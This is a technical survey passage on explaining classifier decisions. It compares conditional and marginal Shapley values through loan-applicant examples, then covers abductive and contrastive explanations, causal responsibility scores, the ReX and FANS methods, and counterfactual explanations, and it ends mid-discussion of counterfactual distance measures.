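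## How Shapley explanations average over missing features

Carl has a job but owns no property. He applies to the lender that accepts only applicants with both, and it rejects him. As before, 40% of its applicants have both, 40% have neither, 10% have only a job and 10% have only property, so its average output is 0.4. Carl's output is 0. A Shapley explanation divides the difference of −0.4 between his job and his lack of property. This requires an average output for someone who has a job and may or may not own property, which the analyst can calculate in two ways.

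### The formula and its two value functions

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published his formula in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a game among players who cooperate. In an explanation, the features are the players and they divide the classifier's output. Let n be the number of features, and let v(S) be the average output when the analyst knows only the features in the set S. Researchers call v the value function. The Shapley value of feature j is

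φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. There are n! orders in which someone could learn the features, and the fraction in square brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. So φ_j is the average change in v when the analyst learns j, over all orders.

The scores always add up to the difference between the output and its average. Two features that change v equally in every combination get equal scores, and a feature that never changes v gets 0. If v is the sum of two functions, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under the two. The Shapley value is the only division with all these properties, as Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, point out. But this result takes v as given. The two usual choices are

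- the conditional expectation, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]
- the marginal expectation, v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

Here x is Carl's input and X is the input of a random applicant. The conditional expectation is the average of f over the applicants who share Carl's known values. For the marginal expectation, the analyst overwrites those entries on every applicant's form with Carl's values and averages f over the results.

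| What the analyst knows about Carl | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| He has a job | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| He owns no property | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |
| Score for his job | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Score for owning no property | −0.6 | −0.45 |

The averages of 0.8 and 0.5 for someone with a job are the ones that conditional and marginal resampling gave for Beth. Learning about the job second changes nothing under either choice, so the job's scores are half of 0.4 and half of 0.1. The two columns would be identical if jobs and property were independent.

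### What SHAP defined and what it computed

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and defined it with the conditional expectation. Computing that exactly requires the distribution of the missing features given every possible set of known ones, which analysts rarely have. The paper therefore proposed two optional simplifications. If the features are independent, the conditional expectation equals the marginal one. If f is also linear, the analyst can skip the averaging and replace each missing feature with its mean. When only Carl's job is known, the definition gives 0.8 and the first simplification gives 0.5. Both simplifications together give 1, because using the mean produces a form with a job and half a property, which the lender accepts.

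Their general-purpose method, Kernel SHAP, uses LIME's regression without the penalty and gives each set S the weight

(n − 1) / ( C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ),

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With these weights the regression coefficients are the Shapley values. The weight is infinite for the empty set and for the complete input, which forces the explanation to match the average output and the actual output exactly. For the missing features, Kernel SHAP copies values from training cases without regard to the known ones. It thus computes marginal Shapley values, although the definition is conditional.

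Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, sort the methods of the time by whether each defines a conditional or marginal version and which version it computes. Kernel SHAP and an older sampling method define the conditional version but compute the marginal one. Quantitative Input Influence (2016) defines and computes a marginal version. The original TreeSHAP, which works on classifiers built from decision trees, estimates the conditional version from the share of training cases that reach each leaf.

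### Setting the entries on the form

Janzing and colleagues argue that Lundberg and Lee's approximation was right and their definition wrong. They start from a causal graph in which real-world attributes, such as having a job and owning a home, may influence one another or share hidden causes. Arrows run from each attribute to the corresponding model input and from each input to the output, but not between inputs.

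Now suppose someone sets the inputs in S to the values x_S. This cuts the arrows from the real attributes to those inputs. The other inputs still record the applicants' real attributes, so their distribution stays the same, including any correlations among them. The average output is therefore

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

which is the marginal expectation. It is the same calculation as for Cheryl's bananas, with the remaining inputs in place of her potassium deficiency.

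Their main example is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where the two features are always equal and are both 0 or both 1, each with probability 1/2. For the input (1, 1), the two versions give the following results.

| What the analyst knows | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Score for x₁ | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Score for x₂ | 1/4 | 0 |

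The conditional version gives x₂ half the credit although f ignores it. This does not violate the rule that a feature which changes nothing gets 0, because the rule applies to v, and learning x₂ changes the conditional v by revealing x₁. Janzing and colleagues accept this but argue that an explanation of f should give 0 to features that f does not depend on.

They also compared the two versions on linear functions, where f is a constant plus the sum of α_j x_j. They took α_j (x_j − E[X_j]) as the correct score for each feature, since these terms add up to the difference between the output and its average. One experiment used three correlated features drawn from a normal distribution, one with a coefficient of zero, and another used ten features, three with a coefficient of zero. The third used real data from smartphone motion sensors, with 10,299 samples. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked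 four of the 561 features at random and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three. The marginal scores were closer to the correct ones in all these settings.

As with Xie and Al-Moubayed's linear probe, the marginal Shapley value of a linear function exactly equals the chosen standard, however strongly the features are correlated, so only sampling error could separate the marginal scores from it. The experiments show that the two definitions give different scores on real data, but they can't show which definition is better, because choosing this standard already favors the marginal one.

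### The case for conditioning

Aas and colleagues had earlier run experiments using the opposite standard, treating the conditional expectation as the correct value function and Kernel SHAP as a poor approximation to it. They argue that v(S) should represent the prediction for someone when only the features in S are known, and that the conditional expectation is the best guess under squared error. Anyone who knew only that Carl has a job should guess 0.8, because 80% of applicants with jobs get the loan.

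Several methods estimate the conditional version. One assumes that the features follow a normal distribution, while another gives more weight to training cases that resemble the instance on the known features. In a simulation with ten skewed, correlated features, a combination of these two reduced the average error from Kernel SHAP's 1.182 to 0.199. TreeSHAP, which is supposed to account for some of the correlation, did no better than Kernel SHAP, with an error of 1.181. In a simpler simulation with three normally distributed features, Kernel SHAP was less accurate than all the alternatives once the correlation exceeded 0.05.

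Aas and colleagues then explained the output of a classifier that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of people's bank transactions. For one customer, the group of related features that raised the predicted risk most according to their method lowered it most according to Kernel SHAP. They trust their own result more because of the simulations, which measured each method's distance from the conditional Shapley value. The simulations are good evidence that Kernel SHAP does not compute what Lundberg and Lee defined, but they do not help decide which definition an explanation should use.

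Their own account also contains a tension. They write in an appendix that it would be "very odd" to give a nonzero score to a feature that has no influence on the prediction. But one of the ten features in their simulations has no influence on the outcome, and its correlation with the others will generally give it a nonzero conditional score even if the fitted model ignores it. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a formula for the size of this effect. If f = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ and both features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the conditional score of x₁ is

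φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂).

With β₁ = 0, β₂ = 1, ρ = 0.8 and both features equal to 1, the feature the model ignores scores 0.4 and the one that determines the output scores 0.6.

Covert and colleagues defend conditioning on other grounds, arguing that it is the only way of removing features that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Marginal expectations can be inconsistent, as in the case of Carl's lender. Half of its applicants have a job, and the marginal expectation is 0.5 for a person with a job and 0 for a person without one. These average to 0.25, but the lender accepts 40% of its applicants. The conditional expectations are 0.8 and 0, which average to 0.4, as predictions for the two halves of the population should.

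Covert and colleagues also show that, under certain conditions, conditional removal lets us interpret the scores as measures of the information that a feature carries. The consistency argument is sound for predictions. But a marginal expectation describes altered forms, and the average over those forms need not match the lender's actual acceptance rate. For example, changing every form to say that the applicant has a job would raise the rate.

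### An attribute that the lender never sees

Suppose another lender accepts everyone who lives in the city centre and rejects everyone else. Its form does not ask about ethnicity. Half of its applicants belong to an ethnic minority, and 20% of these live in the centre, compared with 80% of the other applicants. An auditor obtains the applicants' ethnicity and adds it to the explanation as a feature that f ignores.

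Consider a minority applicant who lives outside the centre. The marginal version assigns −0.5 to her address and 0 to her ethnicity. Under the conditional version, learning her ethnicity first lowers the average output from 0.5 to 0.2, but learning it when her address is already known has no effect. Averaging over the two orders gives −0.15 for her ethnicity and −0.35 for her address.

Kumar and colleagues call the dispute over such cases the "indirect influence" debate. They cite Adler and colleagues, who hold that a feature's information can reach a classifier through other features that predict it. Counting this influence helps expose practices such as redlining, in which a lender uses districts as a stand-in for race. Merrick and Taly, by contrast, find it paradoxical to credit a feature when changing it does not affect the output.

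The marginal score of 0 is correct for the form, since adding a box for ethnicity and changing the answer would not affect the decision. But the score would also be 0 if the lender had chosen address precisely because it tracks ethnicity. The conditional score reflects the difference in outcomes between the two groups, but it explains individual decisions poorly. For example, a minority applicant who lives in the centre gets the loan, and her ethnicity still scores −0.15.

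The conditional score also doesn't always show which attribute a lender uses. If all minority applicants lived outside the centre and everyone else lived inside it, the example would match that of Janzing and colleagues. Address and ethnicity would both score −1/4 for a rejected applicant, whichever of the two f depended on. An auditor who needs to know whether a lender used ethnicity itself therefore needs the marginal version. Comparing the groups' acceptance rates, 20% and 80%, is enough to show how they fare, without Shapley values.

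Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show the same effect in health records from 25,535 Americans. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body-mass index was not an input. The marginal version gave it no importance, but the conditional version gave it some, and the other features' scores shrank when they added it to the explanation. They suggest that an auditor could use this effect to detect a model's hidden dependence on a sensitive feature, but acknowledge that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can also find proxies.

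### Difficulties with either choice

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22. The conditional version requires a model of how all the features are related, which is a large task in itself. The explanation then depends on that second model and on which features the analyst chooses to list, as well as on f.

Suppose that a lender accepts only employed men, and that employment and gender are independent, with half of the applicants employed and half male. For an employed man, the average output is 1/4 when the analyst knows neither feature, 1/2 when the analyst knows one and 1 when the analyst knows both, so each feature scores 3/8. The analyst then adds the applicant's title, "Mr" or "Ms", which always matches gender. The equations that Kumar and colleagues derive for a redundant feature give conditional scores of 5/12 for employment and 1/6 each for gender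 and title. The lender's decisions have not changed, but the score of gender, the sensitive feature, has fallen by more than half, and gender and title together score 1/3, which is less than gender scored before title was added.

The marginal scores stay at 3/8, 3/8 and 0 when f uses the gender entry. But if the lender rewrote f to use the title instead, gender would score 0 and the title 3/8. Marginal scores reliably show which entry f uses, so a lender can easily shift the score from a sensitive entry to a harmless-looking one.

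The marginal version also relies on inputs that may never occur. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a third feature that is always the product of the first two. Resampling it separately produces combinations absent from the model's training data. They also cite Slack and colleagues, who built classifiers that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the mixtures that Kernel SHAP creates, so the explanation makes them look fair. Kumar and colleagues conclude that altering some features while leaving others unchanged is inherently misleading, but that is too strong when an auditor is looking for a hidden rule.

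Other problems arise even when the features are independent and the two versions agree. If f multiplies d features whose averages are all 0, each feature gets 1/d of the output, whatever its value. For inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature scores 1/2.

A high score also doesn't show whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with one input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, which is the maximum. The average output is 0, so the input scores 2. The person might take that score as a reason to raise x further, which would lower the output.

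### The loan applicant and the leukaemia gene

Chen and colleagues describe the marginal version as "true to the model" and the conditional version as "true to the data". They argue that the right choice depends on the application, and they support this with two experiments.

The first experiment uses data from LendingClub, a website where people lend money to one another. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict which borrowers would default and ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values. They then replaced up to ten features, in that order, with their population averages. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking.

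This confirms that marginal scores are a better guide to editing the model's inputs. But the model was a logistic regression, whose log-odds are a weighted sum of the features, so setting a feature to its average changes the log-odds by exactly its marginal score. Chen and colleagues describe the result as help for applicants who want a loan, but applicants can't make all of these changes in their own lives, since one of the features is age.

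In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues aimed to find genes that affect how leukaemia responds to a drug. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from patients, picked 40 of the genes at random, and simulated the drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then trained a Lasso, a type of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by their average scores. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 at every position in the list.

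This is partly because the Lasso tends to keep one of several highly correlated genes and drop the rest, which may include the gene that matters. The marginal version then gives that gene a value of 0, while the conditional version gives it credit because it is correlated with the gene the Lasso kept. The conditional version also credits genes that have no effect on the drug response but are correlated with one that does, so its ranking can suggest which genes to test in the laboratory but does not establish which of them affect the response. Chen and colleagues also found that the marginal version improved when they replaced the Lasso with Elastic Net, which spreads the coefficients over correlated genes. A biologist can therefore address the problem by training a different model and keep the same explanation method.

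Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, agree that both versions have their uses but object to the labels, because a conditional score still depends on f and so is true to the model and the data together. They apply the same function, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, to two cases. In a court, x₁ is a previous offence, x₂ is race and the output is the predicted risk of reoffending. A defendant should learn that race played no part in the prediction, and the marginal version gives it no credit. In a hospital, x₁ is a high heart rate, x₂ is obesity and the output is the predicted risk of a heart attack. They argue that obesity deserves some credit here, because losing weight could lower the patient's heart rate and so the predicted risk.

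The hospital example is less convincing than the court one because it assumes that obesity raises the heart rate. If a third condition caused both, the correlation and the conditional scores could be unchanged, but losing weight might not lower the heart rate. Michiels and colleagues recognise that conditional scores reflect association and that causal knowledge would be better. They use the conditional version because such knowledge is often unavailable, but a patient who wants to know whether to lose weight still needs it.

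Their remedy is to split each conditional score into a direct part and a part that comes from what the feature reveals about the others. When f = x₁ and the perfectly correlated features x₁ and x₂ both equal 1, x₁ gets a direct part of 1/4 and x₂ gets an indirect part of 1/4. The split shows that f does not depend on x₂. But the direct part of x₁ is only half its marginal score of 1/2, because learning x₁ adds nothing once the analyst knows x₂. The direct parts alone would leave a defendant with half of the prediction unexplained.

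### Questions and names

Much of this disagreement is about which question an explanation should answer. For Carl's job, the possible questions and answers are as follows.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much does entering "has a job" on a form change this lender's output, on average over the orders? | 0.05, the marginal score |
| How much does learning that Carl has a job change the best guess of his output, on average over the orders? | 0.2, the conditional score |
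| How would the lender's output for Carl change if he lost his job? | Neither score; it depends on what else would change in his life |

Once an analyst has picked a question, which Shapley value answers it is a matter of fact. Aas and colleagues are right that Kernel SHAP can be far from the conditional Shapley value, and Janzing and colleagues are right that the conditional value does not measure the effect of setting an input. Rozenfeld goes further and calls the conditional version fundamentally unsound. He shows that with two features it equals the average of two causal analyses, one in which x₁ causes x₂ and another in which x₂ causes x₁, and he concludes that it mistakes correlation for causation. That is a good reason not to interpret the conditional scores causally, but it is not a reason to reject them if an analyst only wants to know what Carl's job suggests about his chances.

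People who request an explanation usually want to know what made the classifier return a particular output. The marginal version is the better starting point for that question because it cannot credit a feature that f ignores. Its weakness is that it creates unrealistic combinations of feature values, which is a bigger problem when the features are strongly correlated.

Researchers in 2026 still disagree about which version is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as having "become standard" and sets the marginal one aside. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP use the marginal version by default. Both could be right if the first is describing the research literature and the second the software. The second paper also objects that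 marginal sampling exaggerates the importance of correlated features, a complaint others make about conditioning. The two complaints concern different features. Conditioning can assign importance to an input that f ignores, whereas marginal sampling can overstate the importance of an input that f uses, if f behaves erratically on unrealistic combinations. The same paper notes that existing software for conditional Shapley importance provides no confidence intervals with established guarantees, and aims to supply them.

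*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) defines both the marginal and conditional versions but introduces Shapley values as showing how much a model relies on each feature, which describes only the marginal version. In the linear example in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026), a gene's marginal score is its coefficient times its value, regardless of correlations, while its conditional score also depends on the patient's other values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually "ill-posed" because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. That is fair when nobody has said what the explanation is for. But an auditor's question about whether f uses the ethnicity entry has a right answer, and in the example of the perfectly correlated features, only the marginal version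 gives it.

The names add to the confusion. Many papers call the conditional version "observational" and the marginal one "interventional", and Chen and colleagues write the latter as E[f(x) | do(S)]. "Interventional" is accurate if the variables are entries on a form. But people usually read "an intervention on employment" as someone gaining or losing a job, which the derivation does not cover. Any set of causal arrows among the applicants' real attributes that produced the same distribution of inputs would give the same marginal expectation, so that expectation can't show what would happen if an attribute changed.

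An "interventional" Shapley value averages several comparisons, so even for entries on a form, it is not the effect of one intervention on one applicant. Carl's score for owning no property is −0.45, the average of two differences, −0.4 and −0.5. Both compare a form that says "no property" with the forms of other applicants, the first using those applicants' own employment entries and the second using Carl's. By contrast, changing the property entry on Carl's own form would raise the output from 0 to 1.

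## Explaining one decision: sufficient conditions and minimal changes

Several methods avoid the averaging behind Carl's Shapley scores. Given one form and its decision, they search for sets of feature values that guarantee the decision or would overturn it if changed.

### What fixes a decision and what alters it

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of the instance's own feature values that fixes the class whatever the other values are. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of values whose change alters the class while the others stay as they are. Liu and Lorini define both in their logic. For an instance s with class c, a set of its values is

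- an abductive explanation if every instance that shares those values has class c, and this fails for every smaller part of the set
- a contrastive explanation if some instance that differs from s in exactly those features has another class, and every instance that differs from s in only some of them has class c.

Alice is an employed woman without property who lives in the centre. If "not male" and "not an owner" are fixed, f rejects all four combinations of the other two entries. Neither value is sufficient alone, because f accepts an employed man without property and an employed woman who owns her flat. So {not male, not owner} is an abductive explanation. It is the only one, because any set that omits either value allows that entry to change, and changing it alone gets Alice accepted.

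Her contrastive explanations are {not male} and {not owner}, which correspond to the same two flips. Changing both entries also gets her the loan, but that set is not minimal. No contrastive explanation includes her job, since f accepts nobody without a job.

Either list determines the other. A set of values fixes the decision if and only if no change to the features outside the set alters the class. Whenever a change alters the class, the changed features include a contrastive explanation. A set therefore fixes the decision if and only if it overlaps with every contrastive explanation, and the abductive explanations are the minimal sets that do so. By the same reasoning, the contrastive explanations are the minimal sets that overlap with every abductive one. Alice's two contrastive explanations have one member each, so a set that overlaps with both must contain both values.

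An image's abductive and contrastive explanations can even be identical. In the three-by-three image with a black middle column, any two black pixels are enough to keep the class "bar", and whitening any two is enough to lose it. Both lists consist of the three pairs of black pixels.

### Causes that have a substitute

Dan, another applicant to Alice's lender, is an employed man who owns a flat in the centre, and f accepts him. Under a simple test, an event is a cause if the outcome would have been different without it. Dan's job passes this test, but his gender and his ownership each fail it because either can substitute for the other, even though f would have rejected him if both had been different.

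To handle such cases, Pearl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern developed a theory of actual causation, that is, of whether one particular event caused another. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) sets out two versions of the theory's definition of a cause. In the original version, one may first change some variables other than X, provided that changing all or any of them leaves the outcome as it was. If changing X then alters the outcome, X is a cause. Changing "owner" to 0 leaves Dan accepted, and then changing "male" to 0 gets him rejected, so his gender is a cause of his acceptance.

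The modified version lets us hold other variables only at their actual values, but it allows a cause to consist of several variables. Dan's gender and ownership together are then a cause. Halpern counts each part of a cause as a cause by convention, so the two versions agree here. If a classifier's inputs do not influence one another, changing some of them leaves the others at their actual values anyway, so the causes in the modified sense are the contrastive explanations.

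Responsibility measures how much company a cause needs. Let k be the smallest number of other changes that someone has to make before changing this feature alters the outcome. The feature's responsibility is

r = 1/(1 + k),

or 0 if it is not a cause. Dan's four values compare as follows.

| Dan's value | Abductive explanations with it | Contrastive explanations with it | k | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
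| employed | {employed, male}, {employed, owner} | {employed} | 0 | 1 |
| male | {employed, male} | {male, owner} | 1 | 1/2 |
| owner | {employed, owner} | {male, owner} | 1 | 1/2 |
| centre | None | None | – | 0 |

These numbers are not shares of the output, so they don't have to add up to 1, and Dan's add up to 2. They also shrink as the number of substitutes grows. If a classifier returned "bar" whenever at least one of ten pixels was black, and all ten were black, each pixel would have a responsibility of 1/10.

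In an audit, it matters whether changing a feature alters the decision by itself or only together with another change. Liu and Lorini call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as gender, would alter it. They show that a decision is biased exactly when it has a contrastive explanation made up entirely of protected features. Alice's rejection is biased by this definition. Dan's gender has a responsibility of 1/2 for his acceptance, but the acceptance is not biased, because his property would have got him the loan anyway.

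### Bertossi's scores for a record

Bertossi turns responsibility into a score for each value in a record. He needs only to be able to query the classifier, and he uses label 1 for the outcome to be explained, such as a rejection. A counterfactual intervention is a set of new values that switches the label to 0. From these interventions he defines two kinds of explanation:

- an s-explanation is a set of original values that someone can change to switch the label, where changing only some of those features never switches it
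- a c-explanation is an s-explanation with the fewest changes of all.

His score for a value, x-Resp, is 1 divided by the size of the smallest s-explanation that contains the value. That set consists of the value and k others, so the score equals 1/(1 + k).

In his tennis example, two minimal changes to the sunny day with normal humidity and weak wind turn the answer from "yes" to "no". One changes the humidity to high, and the other changes the outlook to rain and the wind to strong. Humidity therefore scores 1, while outlook and wind score 1/2 each. Bertossi then adds a rule that rain and strong wind never occur together in this region. That rules out the second change, so outlook and wind drop to 0, although the classifier is the same. A responsibility score thus depends on which altered records the analyst allows, and anyone reporting the score should list them.

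Bertossi finds the explanations with answer-set programs, which consist of logical rules and return every solution consistent with them. The rules change one value at a time until the label switches, and each solution describes one altered record. An analyst can add knowledge, such as the rule about rain, without rewriting the rest of the program. But the search can be slow. Bertossi proves that for some classifiers, deciding whether a score exceeds a given threshold is NP-complete, so no known method is efficient in every case.

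He concentrates on c-explanations because they contain exactly the values with the highest responsibility. That would be a mistake in Dan's case, because Dan's only c-explanation is {employed}. A program that looked for the fewest changes would not mention gender, even though it played a role in Dan's acceptance and he might want to know that.

Bertossi identifies another weakness himself. Suppose a feature has ten alternative values and only one of them switches the label. Its responsibility is 1, the same as if all ten did. He therefore describes a generalised score in which the analyst first makes k other changes that leave the label at 1, then draws the feature's new value at random. The score is

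(1 − average label after the draw)/(1 + k).

If the ten alternatives are equally likely and k is 0, the average label is 0.9 and the score is 0.1. A yes-or-no feature has only one alternative, so the formula gives the old score. But the analyst now has to choose a probability distribution, which brings back some of the difficulties of Shapley values. Bertossi notes that treating features as independent can misrepresent correlated ones, and that a sample of real records may capture them better.

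### ReX and the pixels that are enough

A strict abductive explanation for a photograph of a cat would usually have to be very large, because it must guarantee the class whatever the remaining pixels show, and they could show a dog. Chockler and colleagues make the problem manageable by allowing each pixel only two values, its original colour and a masking colour. They define an explanation as a minimal set of pixels for which the classifier still outputs the original class when all the others have the masking colour.

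They also assume that the pixels do not influence one another. They argue that covering a cat's ear in an image leaves the pixels of the eye unchanged. This is correct for edits to an image, and it is compatible with the fact that a real cat's ear usually has an eye below it, because the assumption does not require the parts of real cats to be independent.

Finding exact explanations is intractable, so their software, ReX, approximates them:

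1. It divides the image at random into four rectangles and runs the classifier with every combination of them masked.
2. It gives each rectangle a responsibility of 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other rectangles that it must mask first.
3. It divides the responsible rectangles into four again and repeats the test. If the class depends on two rectangles together, it keeps one intact while it divides the other.
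4. It stops dividing when a piece has fewer than 10 pixels, when all four pieces are equally responsible or when no combination gives the original class.
5. It spreads each piece's responsibility evenly over its pixels, starts again with a new random division and averages the results, by default over 20 rounds.
6. It adds pixels to a masked image, from the most to the least responsible, until the classifier returns the original class.

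In the small image, with white as the masking colour, each black pixel has a responsibility of 1/2 and each white pixel 0. The last step would stop after adding two black pixels. In general, the resulting set of pixels is sufficient but may not be minimal, because ReX never removes a pixel that later ones have made unnecessary. The method also assumes that highly responsible pixels lie in highly responsible rectangles, which Chockler and colleagues support with experiments but do not prove.

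Their general definition of an explanation is stricter than the one they use for images. It requires the chosen pixels to give the same class no matter which of the other pixels are masked, while ReX checks only the image in which all the others are masked. The two conditions agree if uncovering more of the image never changes the class. But in a picture of a cat and a dog, the cat's ear might be enough for "cat" when everything else is masked, and uncovering the dog might change the class. The experiments give some reason to take this possibility seriously, since the network was often more confident about part of an image than about the whole.

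Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other tools on four sets of images and three networks. The other tools only rank pixels, so the researchers applied step 6 to those rankings as well. The table gives the average size of the resulting explanations for ImageNet photographs, as a percentage of the image.

| Network | ReX | Grad-CAM | LIME | RISE | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
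| ResNet50 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 10.3 | 66.9 |
| ViT | 16.9 | 62.8 | 22.5 | 33.6 | 54.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 6.2 | 43.6 |

ReX produced the smallest explanations in all twelve combinations of network and dataset. Their average size was about 5% of the image, according to the paper's introduction, but with ViT they covered 14% to 22%, depending on the dataset. ReX took about 6 seconds per image, including step 6. Grad-CAM took about 4 seconds, but it needs access to the network's internals.

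The results on the other measures are more mixed than the paper's summary of them. The insertion score measures how quickly the network's confidence returns as pixels reappear in order of importance. ReX scored highest in seven of the twelve combinations and LIME in the other five, including all four with ViT. On VOC2012, a dataset with human-drawn outlines of the objects, 64% of ReX's explanation for ResNet50 lay inside the outline, twice the figure for any other tool. On ECSSD, another such dataset, Grad-CAM and LIME did slightly better than ReX.

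The researchers also pasted black patches onto photographs without changing the class, and 97% of ReX's explanation for ResNet50 lay outside the patches. Kernel SHAP came second with 92%, although its explanations covered two thirds of the image, so a method can score high on this test without being very precise.

A small explanation is not necessarily a good one. For a photograph of a ladybird, ReX found that 0.03% of the image, shown on a blank background, was enough for the network to give the same classification. This does not show that the network ignores the rest of the ladybird in the full photograph. The search for the smallest set may also favour pixels that are sufficient only because the altered image is so unlike a normal one.

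ReX is more convincing when it finds several explanations for one image. In a photograph of a starfish, it found four separate sets of pixels, each enough for the network to classify the image as "starfish". If uncovering more of the image never removes that label, then any mask that removes it must hide part of all four sets. This explains why the network's confidence stayed fairly high as the researchers removed ReX's top-ranked pixels. Chockler and colleagues are right that such a result can mean that the image contains substitutes, as Dan's form does, although other researchers treat it as a sign of a poor ranking.

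### FANS and the probability that a change matters

In *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) start with a classifier that returns 1 if x₁ − x₂ is greater than 1, and 0 otherwise. The instance is (1, 1, 1), and masking a feature sets it to its baseline value of 0. Whichever features are masked, x₁ − x₂ is never greater than 1, so the output is always 0. Many methods would therefore give both x₁ and x₃ a score of zero, although the classifier uses x₁ and ignores x₃.

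Their method, FANS, also considers other inputs that resemble the instance on the features under test. One such input for x₁ is (1, −0.5, 1), where the difference is 1.5 and the output is 1. Setting x₁ to 0 in this input changes the output, but setting x₃ to 0 does not. FANS can therefore tell the two features apart, but the result concerns inputs like this one rather than the original instance. No replacement of x₁ by its baseline would have changed the original output.

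The causal diagram has four variables. X is an input from the dataset, and S is the set of features that the analyst perturbs. Arrows run from X and S to X̃, an input that is close to the instance on the features in S. Arrows also run from X̃ and S to Y, the prediction after the perturbation. For Chen and colleagues, the cause is the act of perturbing S, and the effect is a change in the prediction by more than a threshold c. Responsibility instead concerns whether a feature value caused the original prediction.

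They combine two probabilities from Pearl's work:

- The probability of necessity applies to cases where perturbing S changed the prediction. It is the chance that the prediction would have stayed the same without that perturbation.
- The probability of sufficiency applies to cases where S was left alone and the prediction stayed the same. It is the chance that perturbing S would have changed it.

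Chen and colleagues take "without that perturbation" to mean perturbing all the other features. If it meant leaving the input alone, the first probability would always be 1, since an unaltered input gives an unaltered prediction. The score weights each of the two probabilities by how often its condition occurs and adds them. It is high when perturbing S tends to change the prediction and perturbing the other features does not.

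The word "sufficient" is easy to misread because it means different things for abductive explanations and in FANS. An abductive explanation is sufficient because keeping its values is enough to keep the decision. In FANS, a set S is sufficient if perturbing it is enough to change the prediction, which is closer to a contrastive explanation. FANS measures necessity as whether the prediction stays the same when everything outside S is perturbed, which is closer to what an abductive explanation guarantees.

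FANS estimates each probability in two stages. For sufficiency, the first stage perturbs the features outside S and draws a sample of real inputs, favouring those that are close to the instance on the features outside S and whose prediction hardly changed. The second stage perturbs S in these inputs and counts how often the prediction changes. For necessity, FANS swaps the two perturbations and the two outcomes. Each perturbation gives every eligible feature a probability of 1/2 of being replaced by its baseline value. In theory, the analyst should choose the threshold c and the size of the neighbourhood to maximise the score. FANS sets both by rules of thumb, so it is not guaranteed to find the maximum.

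To produce an explanation, FANS uses gradients to search for the set S with the highest score. Chen and colleagues tested it on three image datasets, with 4,000 images from each, and three datasets of graphs (networks of linked items). It came first in eleven of the twelve image comparisons, though some margins were tiny, such as 63.6 against 63.5 on one test that removes features from small colour photographs (CIFAR10).

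The gap was wider on Citeseer, one of the graph datasets. Removing the features that FANS chose changed 76% of the predictions, compared with 52% for the next best method, and keeping only those features changed none. These tests resemble the two properties that FANS optimises, so FANS was likely to do well on them. Versions of FANS without one of its two parts did much worse on one test or the other. Only one dataset had known correct explanations. On that dataset, FANS recovered 58% of the twelve most important features, third behind methods that recovered 62% and 60%.

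### Explanations and attacks

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the instance that receives a different class, usually as close as possible to the original. A lender might tell an applicant that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have got them the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed a widely used way to find such versions, which Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues, in *FIMAP*, restate. For an instance x and a desired output y′, the analyst looks for the input x′ that minimises

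λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term is small when the output is close to the desired one, and the second is the distance from the original input. The analyst raises λ until the output is close enough.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a classifier return the wrong class, and an attacker can find one by minimising the same formula. In *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2021), Elliott, Law and Russell describe counterfactual explanations of classifiers as "simply adversarial perturbations, by a different name". Chapman-Rounds and colleagues (2021) add that counterfactual explanations must also be feasible and plausible.

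The limits on the change strongly affect what the search finds. Suppose a lender's score is 3 × income + savings, in suitable units, and an applicant is 6 points short. At least three "smallest" changes would make up the 6 points.

| What the analyst minimises | Change in income | Change in savings |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features changed | +2 | 0 |
| Sum of the squared changes | +1.8 | +0.6 |
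| Largest single change | +1.5 | +1.5 |

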